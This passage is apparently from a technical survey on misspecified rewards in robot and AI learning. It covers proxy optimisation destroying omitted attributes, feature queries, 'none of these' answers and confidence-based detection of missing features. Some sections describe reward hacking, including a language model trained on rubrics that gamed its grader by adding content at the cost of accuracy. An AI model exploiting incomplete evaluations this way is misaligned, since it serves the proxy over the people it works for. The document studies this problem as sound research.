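In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of trade-off. In their model, the person's utility U increases with each of the world's L attributes. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if its cost C(s), which also increases with each attribute, is at most zero. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the robot a proxy for U that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

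They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute reaches its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the resources this frees to raise one that the proxy covers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so total utility is highest, at 20, with 5 of each. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy is highest with about 7.1 of each attribute it includes and none of the others, for a total utility of 14.1. Maximizing the proxy would therefore leave a community that started with 4 of each, a total of 16, worse off. In their simulation, utility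 rose at first and then fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes were in the proxy.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact for every u.) This holds, for example, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never approach zero. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A robot arm often can't meet this second condition, because its distance from a person can't fall below zero, though contact can still be harmful.

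In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It doesn't guarantee harm, because the lower limits may stop the process early. In one of Neth's examples, utility starts at 4 and ends at about 4.25, even though one of the two features has fallen to its minimum. The regret is still considerable, because the best possible value is about 6.6. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, though an incomplete objective can do harm there too. Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and any state that minimises it would be worse than the present. Pursuing the proxy to the end then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. This condition is more useful because people can check it by asking whether any possible gain elsewhere would make up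 for losing something completely.

These results describe the long-run behavior of a robot that gives omitted attributes no weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) considers an agent that partly shares the person's goals but also responds to an incomplete evaluation. It proves that the agent never puts more effort into the unevaluated aspects than would be best for the person, and usually puts in less, though it may still put in some.

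There is some evidence of this in language models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions using rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria much like the feature lists here. Even when the grader used in training was accurate, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The judges were language models, and the link between the rubric's design and the decline is correlational. The medical model trained with the accurate grader also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate benchmark that also uses rubrics. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the rubrics rewarded adding content and mostly left out its drawbacks.

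An objective that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off wrongly. A restaurant's AI system might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that objectives of this kind can lead to any outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, including the one that people like least. They show that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Ordinary questions can correct this kind of error because the right trade-off is already in the hypothesis space.

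### Updating the reward along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because if the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only as far as doing so raises the proxy's value.

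The person then includes in the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, so any improvement in the proxy near the current state also increases utility. As the world changes, other attributes become more important and the person updates the proxy. This works as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person makes these updates. If the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest and lowest yields, the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

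Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one currently matters, when people usually use a proxy because they can't. Holding the omitted attributes constant raises the same difficulty. Neth also describes a less demanding version, in which the person only has to sense whether things are getting better or worse overall. If things get worse, the person stops the robot and tries to construct a better proxy. This version doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the start. In the mug example, the person would have to notice that something was wrong with the robot's movement, and someone would then have to work out that the missing feature was height.

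## Asking which of the listed features matters

A person who prefers one route to another can often explain why, but an ordinary comparison records only the choice. With feature queries, the robot also asks which feature accounts for the preference, or how it should treat a particular feature. This helps the robot learn its weights from fewer comparisons, but the answer has to be a feature that the robot already has.

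### Naming the feature behind a choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second part to each comparison. After the person chooses between two trajectories, the robot asks which one of the F features in its reward was most responsible for that preference.

To learn from this answer, the robot needs to know how likely people with different weights are to name each feature. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

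P(f | w) = exp(γ · |w_f| · |φ_f(A) − φ_f(B)|) / (sum of the same expression over all F features)

Here γ sets how reliably people identify the feature, as β does for comparisons. (The main formula in the paper omits the absolute value around the weight, but Basu and colleagues include it when they fit γ to people's answers. Without it, people would hardly ever name something they strongly dislike.)

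The robot multiplies this probability by the probability of the person's choice. It treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so someone can misjudge the comparison and still give a useful reason. In the mug example, with β and γ both at 1, a person who puts the laptop first picks A with probability 0.77 and names the laptop with probability 0.77. If the person does both, the robot's belief in the laptop-first weights rises from 50% to 92%, as much as if it had asked the same comparison question twice and got the same answer.

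The person's reason can also be informative when their choice isn't. Suppose one route keeps a clearance of 3 from both the laptop and the person, and another keeps a clearance of 1 from both. The first is better by 2.0 under either set of weights, so the robot learns nothing from the choice. But if the person names the laptop as the reason, the robot's belief in the laptop-first weights still rises to 77%.

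Basu and colleagues select questions by volume removal, extended to cover every combination of choice and feature. Their method still gives the highest possible score to a question comparing two trajectories that match on all the listed features, a flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal.

The simulations used a self-driving car with seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. They covered 20 true rewards, with up to 40 questions for each. When the simulated users made no mistakes, feature queries gave significantly better results than comparisons alone on all four measures. The evidence was strongest for the probability the robot assigned to the true weights and weakest for the accuracy of its single best guess. Regret also fell. The advantage remained when the simulated users made mistakes, but it shrank towards zero as their choice of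 features became closer to random.

To set realistic noise levels, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with a few real people. The estimated consistency of their choices, β, was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 when they also named a feature. For a reward gap of 1, that would raise the share of correct choices from 83% to over 99%. But the two methods chose different questions. Basu and colleagues note that their feature-naming method picked pairs that differed in very few features, which may be easier to compare. Those pairs also had smaller reward gaps, and β depends on the size of the gaps. Someone who is right 83% of the time would have a β of 1.6 if the gaps were 1, but 5.65 if they were about 0.28. So the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people made fewer mistakes, though most of them thought that naming features helped them compare.

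People can also answer "I don't know" to the feature part, in which case the robot learns only from the choice. For one true reward, allowing this answer raised the final probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. Basu and colleagues then tried to predict and avoid the questions people would skip, assuming that people skip when all the features contribute about equally. The probability fell to 0.003, about as low as with no feature queries. They suspect that volume removal works badly with this model of skipping.

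In the main user study, 10 students answered 20 questions of each kind. They then compared the resulting driving in 10 new situations, and 74% of the time they chose the car that had learned from feature queries. The comparison is fair in the number of trajectory pairs but not in effort, since each feature query requires two answers. Participants did say the extra work was worthwhile.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list of reasons fixed. People label each choice with one or more reasons from the list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and a neural network learns to predict both the choices and the reasons. A simulated off-road robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs with the learned reward and 67.5% without it. The robot without the learned reward had no human feedback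 at all, so this difference doesn't isolate what the reasons added.

### Learning from what people leave out

If someone explains a choice by mentioning colour and shape, they probably didn't care much about weight. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) build this inference into a learner in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. In their main task, a person says which of two mushrooms is better, compares them feature by feature, and describes in words which features mattered. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, weight and smell.

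The learner fits its reward to both choices between whole mushrooms and choices between single features, and weighting them equally worked best. This method requires a reward that splits into a separate score for each feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view about bounciness or colour.

The descriptions let the learner create extra data. Suppose a person prefers a light, green mushroom to a heavy, red one and mentions only the colour. The learner infers that they would also prefer a heavy, green mushroom to a light, red one, and adds that comparison to its training set. If the pair differs in five features the person doesn't mention, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap their values, each of which can produce a new comparison. Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair, because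 a feature that was irrelevant to this choice may matter in another.

In simulations, combining feature comparisons with swapping learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than either technique alone, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The gain was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A second task used eight features of airline flights and people's written descriptions of what they wanted. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The combined method again learned faster than ordinary comparisons.

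A study with 36 people on the mushroom task gave similar results. Participants who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences, took longer and were more frustrated than those who made ordinary comparisons. Those who made ordinary comparisons and also described the important features showed no significant increase in difficulty, time or frustration. But with only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. Peng and colleagues also told participants which reward function to follow, so nobody's preferences depended on anything outside the six features.

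### Detecting features that demonstrations taught poorly

A robot can use earlier demonstrations to decide which features to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues propose measuring how much each feature varies across those demonstrations. A feature should stay similar if the person attends to it and vary widely if they neglect it.

The robot calculates the variance σᵢ² of each feature across the demonstrations and considers every set U of features that the person might have neglected:

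P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) · (product over i in U of P(σᵢ² | neglected)) · (product over the other features of P(σᵢ² | attended to))

The robot then picks the most probable set. If all sets are equally probable beforehand, this is equivalent to testing each feature separately and flagging it if its variance is more typical of neglect than of attention.

What counts as typical depends on the feature and the task. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features. They repeatedly draw 10 demonstrations, calculate the variances and fit one distribution for when the demonstrator attends to a feature and another for when the demonstrator neglects it. A language model first removes features that look irrelevant, since these vary widely too. This also keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra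 feature.

High variance could mean that the person was either indifferent to a feature or distracted from it, so the robot asks. For example, it says that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns from these, it assumes that the person paid close attention to the named feature and little to the others. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

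In simulations with four relevant features, this method recovered more reward than asking about random features whenever the demonstrations had neglected one feature. It recovered nearly as much as a version that was given the neglected feature in advance. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, the size of its advantage over random questions depended on which two.

The results with people are weaker. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm through the mug task under three conditions, in which the robot gave no guidance, showed the movement it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse. The gain also depended on a special weighting of the demonstrations. When the robot weighted them all equally, the new demonstrations reduced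 the reward by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by allowing the robot to interpret what the person does next.

Participants also interpreted the wording differently. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as they could, so their demonstrations conflicted. In the condition where the robot showed its movement, participants often misjudged which feature it was getting wrong, but this was the only condition in which they could have seen a problem with something that wasn't on the list.

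### Aiming comparisons at those features

In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the new demonstrations with comparisons, which take much less physical effort. The robot first edits its belief about the weights, which it approximates with a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution). It erases what the demonstrations implied about the underspecified features and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The pull is stronger the more confident a language model is that a feature is irrelevant.

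Information gain is then higher for comparisons that differ in the underspecified features, because the uncertainty is about those features. Over 20 simulated configurations, the average advantage over standard querying was 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where a robot carried a utensil past a stove and a person. The demonstrations had not accounted for the distance to the person or whether the utensil pointed at the person.

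In their 12-person study, Merker and colleagues tested the edited belief and the explanations that name the underspecified features, separately and together. Each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload participants reported. However, every participant started from the same simulated demonstrations, and the robot was always given the feature that those demonstrations underspecified. The study therefore shows the effect of correct explanations but doesn't test the step that detects underspecified features.

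In simulation, explanations sometimes made the learned reward worse. With one underspecified feature, the reward improved quickly and then declined as the robot asked more questions. With the standard belief, explanations left the robot worse off in the long run than ordinary questions did. The answers concerned only the named feature, so the robot couldn't learn from them how to balance it against the rest. The model also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so as one weight grows, the others have to shrink. Suppose four features each have a true weight of 0.5. If the laptop weight rises to 0.9 and the other three stay equal, they can be no more than about 0.25 each, and the robot will treat the laptop as more than three times as important as any other feature. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest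 widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

If the robot wrongly flags a feature that the person taught well, it discards a good belief and has to relearn it. Wrongly labeling a feature irrelevant could be harder to correct. The language model is instructed to use that label when a feature's importance is unclear, and the robot then assumes the feature's weight is near zero. With explanations, the robot also assumes that the person's answers don't depend on the feature, so the answers can't correct the mistake, and the robot can end up treating the feature as if it were missing from the list.

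### When the real reason is not on the list

All of these methods need a list of candidate features before they start. They can determine the weight of a listed feature, but they can't add a new one, and a missing feature can distort the answers about the others.

In the three-route example, the person picked A over B because B passes too close to them. Suppose the robot then asks why, and its list contains only time and laptop exposure. Laptop exposure counts against A, so "time" is the only listed answer that makes sense. With β and γ both at 1, the choice of A raises the belief in the wrong laptop weight, −0.5, from 50% to 70%. The answer "time" raises it further, to 84%, because someone who cares little about the laptop is more likely to give that answer. Asking for a reason has made the robot more confident in its mistake. (Basu and colleagues mention an alternative model in which people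 name only features that favour their choice. Both laptop weights would then predict "time", and the belief would stay at 70%.)

People do give substitute answers of this kind. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) describes someone looking for unfurnished accommodation. If a system asks what type they want, they may say "an apartment", because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The system then records a preference for apartments that the person doesn't have.

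The method of Peng and colleagues would have a different problem. If the person says "it came too close to me" and the software finds no match on the list, every listed feature counts as unmentioned. Applied literally, the swapping rule would exchange all the listed values of A and B and keep the label. The training set would then contain both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", which pushes the learned weights towards zero even for features the person cares about.

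Variance can't directly reveal a missing feature either, because the robot has no measurements of it. If the robot's features leave out people, a demonstrator who steers around people standing in different places will pass the laptop at varying distances, and the robot may mistakenly ask about the laptop.

### What a "none of these" answer would add

The obvious fix is to let people answer "none of these". This differs from "I don't know", which Basu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the listed features matter about equally. Someone who objects to how close the robot came knows their reason. If they have to answer "I don't know", the robot discards that reason but still learns from their choice, which is misleading in this case.

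To use the new answer, the robot needs a probability for it. One way is to extend the model of Basu and colleagues with a number m ≥ 0 for how much the unlisted reason contributed to the difference in reward:

P(none | w, m) = exp(γm) / (exp(γm) + sum over listed features of exp(γ · |w_i| · |φ_i(A) − φ_i(B)|))

The robot also has to reinterpret the choice, since the unlisted reason presumably favoured the route that the person picked. It therefore adds m to the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. For "A or B?", the possible answers have these effects:

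| Answer to "why?" | Belief in the wrong laptop weight |
|---|---|
| Robot doesn't ask | 70% |
| "Time" | 84% |
| "I don't know" | 70% |
| "None of these", if the robot assumes m = 1 | 75% |
| "None of these", if the robot assumes m = 4 | 53% |

The true value of m in this example is 4. With that value, the robot correctly attributes the choice mainly to an unlisted reason and learns little about the laptop. If it instead assumes the unlisted reason was minor, it concludes that the listed ones must have been minor too, and ends up worse off than if it hadn't asked.

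The robot cannot calculate m, because it doesn't know what the reason is. This is a general problem with "none of the above" hypotheses. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, observe that attempts to formalise evidence had assumed that each hypothesis assigns a known probability to every observation. They extend the theory to cases where several such likelihoods are possible. The robot would then use a range for m and accept a range of conclusions, here from 53% to 75%. A cruder option is to ignore the whole comparison whenever the person answers "none of these". The belief then stays at 50%, but the robot also loses what the choice revealed about the listed features.

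People may not use the option much. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which issue had mattered most to people's vote. When interviewers read out five issues but also accepted others, 8% of people named something else. When they asked the question openly, 43% gave an answer that wasn't among the five. Taken at face value, only about one in five people with an unlisted issue in mind mentioned it once they had heard the list. (The list may also have changed some people's minds about what mattered most.)

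Language models can have the same weakness, which matters if they are used to match a person's words to the list, as GPT-4 was by Peng and colleagues. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on hard selection problems. The models never chose "none of the above" when a valid answer existed, but when none existed, they chose it only between 3% and 61% of the time, depending on the model.

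A "none of these" answer is strong evidence that a feature is missing, but any other answer is only weak evidence that the list is complete. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that a feature is missing, and people answer "none of these" 20% of the time if one is missing and 2% of the time by mistake if none is. One such answer raises the belief to 53%, while any other answer lowers it only to about 8%.

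The option also changes which questions are worth asking. Without it, comparing a high and a low path with the same listed features gave no information. With it, at these rates, the comparison gives about 0.03 bits if the two paths differ in whatever is missing. That is still far less than the 0.22 bits from "A or B?" at the start of the mug example, so a robot that maximises information gain would ask about the listed features first and turn to the matched pair only once the weights were nearly settled.

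Asking about the listed features before asking an open question may be the wrong order for people. Pew Research Center reports that people answering an open question are much more likely to mention considerations raised in earlier closed questions. After ten questions about the laptop, a person asked "Is there anything else?" may just say more about the laptop. Survey researchers sometimes ask an open question in a pilot study and use the responses to write the list of choices for a closed one. A robot could likewise ask what mattered before it shows any features. It would still need a way to measure what the person described, such as "too close to me".

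## Detecting that no modelled reward explains a correction or demonstration

A person can also show, without answering any question, that the robot's list of features is incomplete. They may push the arm or demonstrate the task in a way that would be an odd choice under every reward the robot can represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that treats such a push as a sign that the robot's model is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues extended it to demonstrations in 2020.

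The robot uses β, the setting for how noisy a person's choices are, to measure how well its modelled rewards explain a correction or demonstration. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β from the person's input instead of fixing it in advance, and they interpret it as the robot's confidence that its rewards can explain what the person did.

### Estimating the weights and the confidence together

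The robot keeps a joint belief over the weights and β, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

b′(w, β) ∝ P(input | w, β) · b(w, β)

Suppose the person demonstrates one of three routes for the mug. Routes A and B have the same clearances from the laptop and the person as before, (3, 1) and (1, 3). A middle route passes close to both, with clearances of (1, 1). The robot considers two lists of weights: (1, 0), for someone who cares only about the laptop, and (0, 1), for someone who cares only about the clearance from the person. The Boltzmann model gives these probabilities:

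| Demonstration | Weights | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | Only the laptop matters | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.995 |
| Route A | Only the person matters | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Middle route | Only the laptop matters | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Middle route | Only the person matters | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

In this example, all six combinations of weights and β start out equally likely. If the person demonstrates route A, the belief in the laptop weights rises from 50% to 83%, and the most likely β for those weights is 3. If the person demonstrates the middle route, perhaps because the other two run along the edge of the table, the belief in each list of weights stays at 50%, but the belief that β is zero rises from 33% to 75%.

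The robot learns nothing about the weights from an input it attributes to β = 0. If β were fixed at a high value, the robot would favour whichever weights explained the input slightly better, even if none explained it well.

Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot raise a flag when confidence is low for every hypothesis:

for every w, the most likely β given w is below a threshold ε

With ε = 1, the middle route raises the flag. Route A doesn't, because one list of weights explains it well.

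The test only makes sense if every weight vector w has the same length. The Boltzmann model depends on the product βw, so w = (1, 0) with β = 3 predicts the same behaviour as w = (3, 0) with β = 1. If w could have any length, the robot could get the same prediction with any positive β, so Bobu and colleagues restrict w to length 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same equivalence to show that an expert who is noisier or more consistent than the learner assumes behaves just like one with a rescaled reward.

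Even with this restriction, the size of β depends on the units of the features, so no single threshold works for every task. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε with a few simulated trajectories.

### What 12 people's demonstrations showed

A real robot arm has too many possible trajectories to compare a demonstration with all of them, so Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500, each planned for a random list of weights. They then computed the robot's belief over 19 lists of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Its model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

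Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. In one scenario, they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot's model accounted for. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. As a result, the most likely β was about 1 when the robot combined all 12, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone. The robot still identified the correct weights.

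In another scenario, participants tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the model left out. The belief then spread almost evenly over the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β, both for a single demonstration and for all 12 together.

These results support the basic idea in two clear-cut cases. But Bobu and colleagues present them as plots of the robot's belief and don't report how often a fixed threshold would raise a false alarm or overlook a missing feature.

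### Estimating confidence from a push

During a correction, the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing, and calculating β and the weights together is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, without the weights, by checking whether the person could have achieved the same result with less effort.

Write u for the push, as a list of the forces it applies to the robot's joints, and ξᵤ for the path it implies. The model assumes that people weigh the reward of that path against the effort of pushing:

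P(u | w, β) ∝ exp(β(w·φ(ξᵤ) − λ‖u‖²))

Here λ sets how much people dislike effort. Now compare the actual push only with pushes that would have produced the same modelled features. The reward term w·φ is the same for all of them, so it cancels:

P(u | φ, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / (integral of exp(−βλ‖u′‖²) over every push u′ with the same modelled features)

This integral is hard to compute exactly. Bobu and colleagues let u′ range over all possible pushes instead, with a heavy penalty, also multiplied by β, on those that change the modelled features differently. They then approximate the integral with a Gaussian centred on u*, the smallest push that produces the observed features. If a push has k dimensions, the integral is roughly proportional to exp(−βλ‖u*‖²) · β^(−k/2), so:

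log P = −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

The best estimate of β makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), and therefore:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The estimate is high if the person pushed about as efficiently as possible and low if they wasted effort, as judged by the modelled features. (The 2018 version leaves out λ. Its value doesn't matter much, because it only rescales the estimates.)

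Suppose the robot models only the height of the mug, and the person pushes the arm with a force of 3 down and 4 sideways, away from themselves. If sideways force doesn't affect height, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 straight down. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂ is 2/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If the person had pushed only 0.5 sideways, β̂ would be 4. In the first case, most of the effort went into something the robot's model leaves out.

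If a hard push changes none of the modelled features, then u* = 0 and β̂ is low, so the robot can detect that no modelled reward justifies the person's effort. This is an advantage over asking the person to compare two paths with the same modelled features, where every candidate reward predicts that both answers are equally likely.

### Learning less from a push the model can't explain

In the example, the sideways push also lowered the mug, so the standard rule for corrections would teach the robot to stay closer to the table. If the person only wanted more space, this is unintended learning. Bobu and colleagues reduce it by multiplying the step by a number s between 0 and 1:

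new w = old w + α · s · (φ(implied path) − φ(planned path))

s = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀)

Here p is the probability that the modelled features explain the push, given β̂. L₁ is the likelihood of the new feature totals if they do. L₀ is their likelihood if they don't, in which case the robot treats the change in features as random noise around its planned path. If L₁ and L₀ are equal, then s = p, so a push with a 20% chance of being about the modelled features moves the weights a fifth as far as usual. At s = 1 this is the standard rule, and at s = 0 the robot keeps its old weights. (L₁ depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.)

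Calculating p requires the typical values of β̂ both when the corrected feature is in the model and when it isn't. To find them, the researchers collected pushes from people who had been told which feature to correct, then fitted a distribution to the β̂ values in each case. People often change several features by accident, so the robot calculates p separately for each feature.

The designer must also choose the width of the noise distribution behind L₀. If it is far too narrow or far too wide, L₀ approaches zero and s approaches 1, so the robot goes back to learning from everything. Bobu and colleagues had to tune the width by hand.

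### Whether it reduced unintended learning

The calibration data came from 12 people, who each corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its orientation. The robot didn't learn during these trials. Bobu and colleagues later calculated β̂ for the recorded pushes while varying which features the robot's model contained. The estimate was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Without that feature, β̂ was close to zero, but the pushes still changed the other features noticeably. A robot using the standard rule would have learned from those changes.

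A second study with 12 participants tested the method while the robot was learning. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the relevant feature was in the robot's model in one task and missing in the other. Each participant corrected the robot when it used the standard rule and when it used the new one, including any further changes they didn't want.

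When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the new rule (p = 0.001). Regret here means the difference in features between the desired and actual paths, not a loss of reward. The robot's weights also shifted less as it learned (p = 0.0025). When the feature was in the model, neither measure differed significantly between the two rules, so there was no sign that the extra caution did harm.

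Participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find that the robot completed or understood the task better. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still can't do what the person wants.

The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same experiments on corrections, so they aren't independent confirmations of the result. Participants also saw the desired path beforehand, which probably made their corrections clearer than they would be in a real home.

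### Low confidence in shared control

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same signal when a person and a robot jointly control the robot's arm. The robot infers which of several known goals the person is heading for and helps them reach it. If the person has a different goal, the help gets in the way.

For each known goal, the robot calculates how much the person's movements so far have added to the cost of reaching it. The extra cost is the cost so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole task. The estimate then resembles the one for corrections:

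β̂ = tk / (2(c + extra cost))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions of the robot's action, and c is a constant that keeps the estimate finite. The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 1. If β̂ is 4, the person has 25% of the control and the robot has 75%. If β̂ is 1 or less, the person has full control.

Basing the robot's help on the probability of the most likely goal instead can mislead it. Suppose the robot knows two goals, and the person's movements have a likelihood of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. Neither goal explains the movements, but once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the robot assigns 99.9% to the first. Zurek and colleagues saw this happen with a path to a goal that the robot didn't know. The probability of one of the known goals quickly rose to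 1, which would have left the person with no control, while β̂ stayed low enough to leave them in full control.

Eleven people tested the method by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. Two of the tasks, reaching a new goal and pouring from a cup, were initially unknown to the robot. In these tasks, participants pressed significantly fewer keys and stayed significantly closer to the intended path than with an older method, which gave more help as the arm approached the predicted goal. They did about as well as with no assistance, because the robot mostly didn't intervene. When the goal was already known, the new method was about as good as the older one.

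The robot here lacks a whole goal or skill, which may be easier to notice than one missing feature in a task it otherwise models correctly. Zurek and colleagues also point out that a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal could look like someone doing something new.

### Low confidence when nothing is missing

Unskilled or unusual behaviour also lowers β. In another scenario of the demonstration study, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot's model included. The model summed the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration would have lowered the cup to the table immediately and kept it there, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration of this kind gave the robot no clear answer, although all 12 together led it to the correct weights with reasonably high confidence.

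Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the robot has the wrong set of rewards or the wrong model of how people behave. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns language models trained on people's comparisons, interprets the same parameter, β, differently. It varies β to give less weight to answers that cognitive biases may have distorted. Under either interpretation, the system learns less from an input with a low β, but only Bobu and colleagues' interpretation gives the robot a reason to look for a missing feature.

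A more detailed model of people can make the ambiguity worse. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature. With that model, a robot that sees the middle route could conclude that the person wasn't paying attention to either clearance. It would then ask about the clearances, although the person's real concern was the edge of the table.

The robot may also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed a cheaper packet that contained more. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

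The same problem can affect the method for corrections, because β̂ is calculated as if the person could have made the smallest push u*. Someone sitting at the side of the table may be able to reach the arm only at an awkward angle. Their push will look wasteful even if they only want to change a feature that the robot already has. The middle route is also ambiguous, because the robot would see the same demonstration and raise the same flag if the person couldn't physically guide the arm along A or B.

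Freedman and colleagues measured the regret caused by such mistakes in simulated grids with patches of lava to avoid. They compared a robot that was wrong about the person's options with one that knew them. The average regret was 2.06 when the robot's set of options only partly overlapped with the person's and the best option was one the person didn't have. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options and a better one, and about zero when the sets partly overlapped but both included the best option. A few extreme cases, with regret of up to 24.7, raised the 2.06 average, and the median regret was zero for every kind of mistake.

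In one case, the simulated person had only poor paths to choose from and picked the better one. It was the longest path in the robot's set and crossed the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues didn't have the robot estimate β, but that probably wouldn't have helped, because a liking for lava explains the demonstration very well. If the robot had assumed that nobody likes lava, the same path would have looked irrational and could have triggered a warning. So a wrong assumption about the person's options can cause either a false alarm or a confident mistake.

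A demonstration outside the robot's assumed set of options is much easier to deal with. The robot has observed something its model ruled out, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then return to some safe default behaviour.

### High confidence when something is missing

The flag can also fail to appear when it should. In the remaining scenario of the demonstration study, participants again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and after one of these the robot became highly confident that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, without keeping away from the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for the example that Bobu and colleagues show. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed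 fairly low, but it still slightly favoured the laptop as the explanation.

More varied input can help with this problem. If the person demonstrates the task with the laptop in several places, distance to the laptop will explain some demonstrations and not others. But two features that always change together will still be impossible to tell apart.

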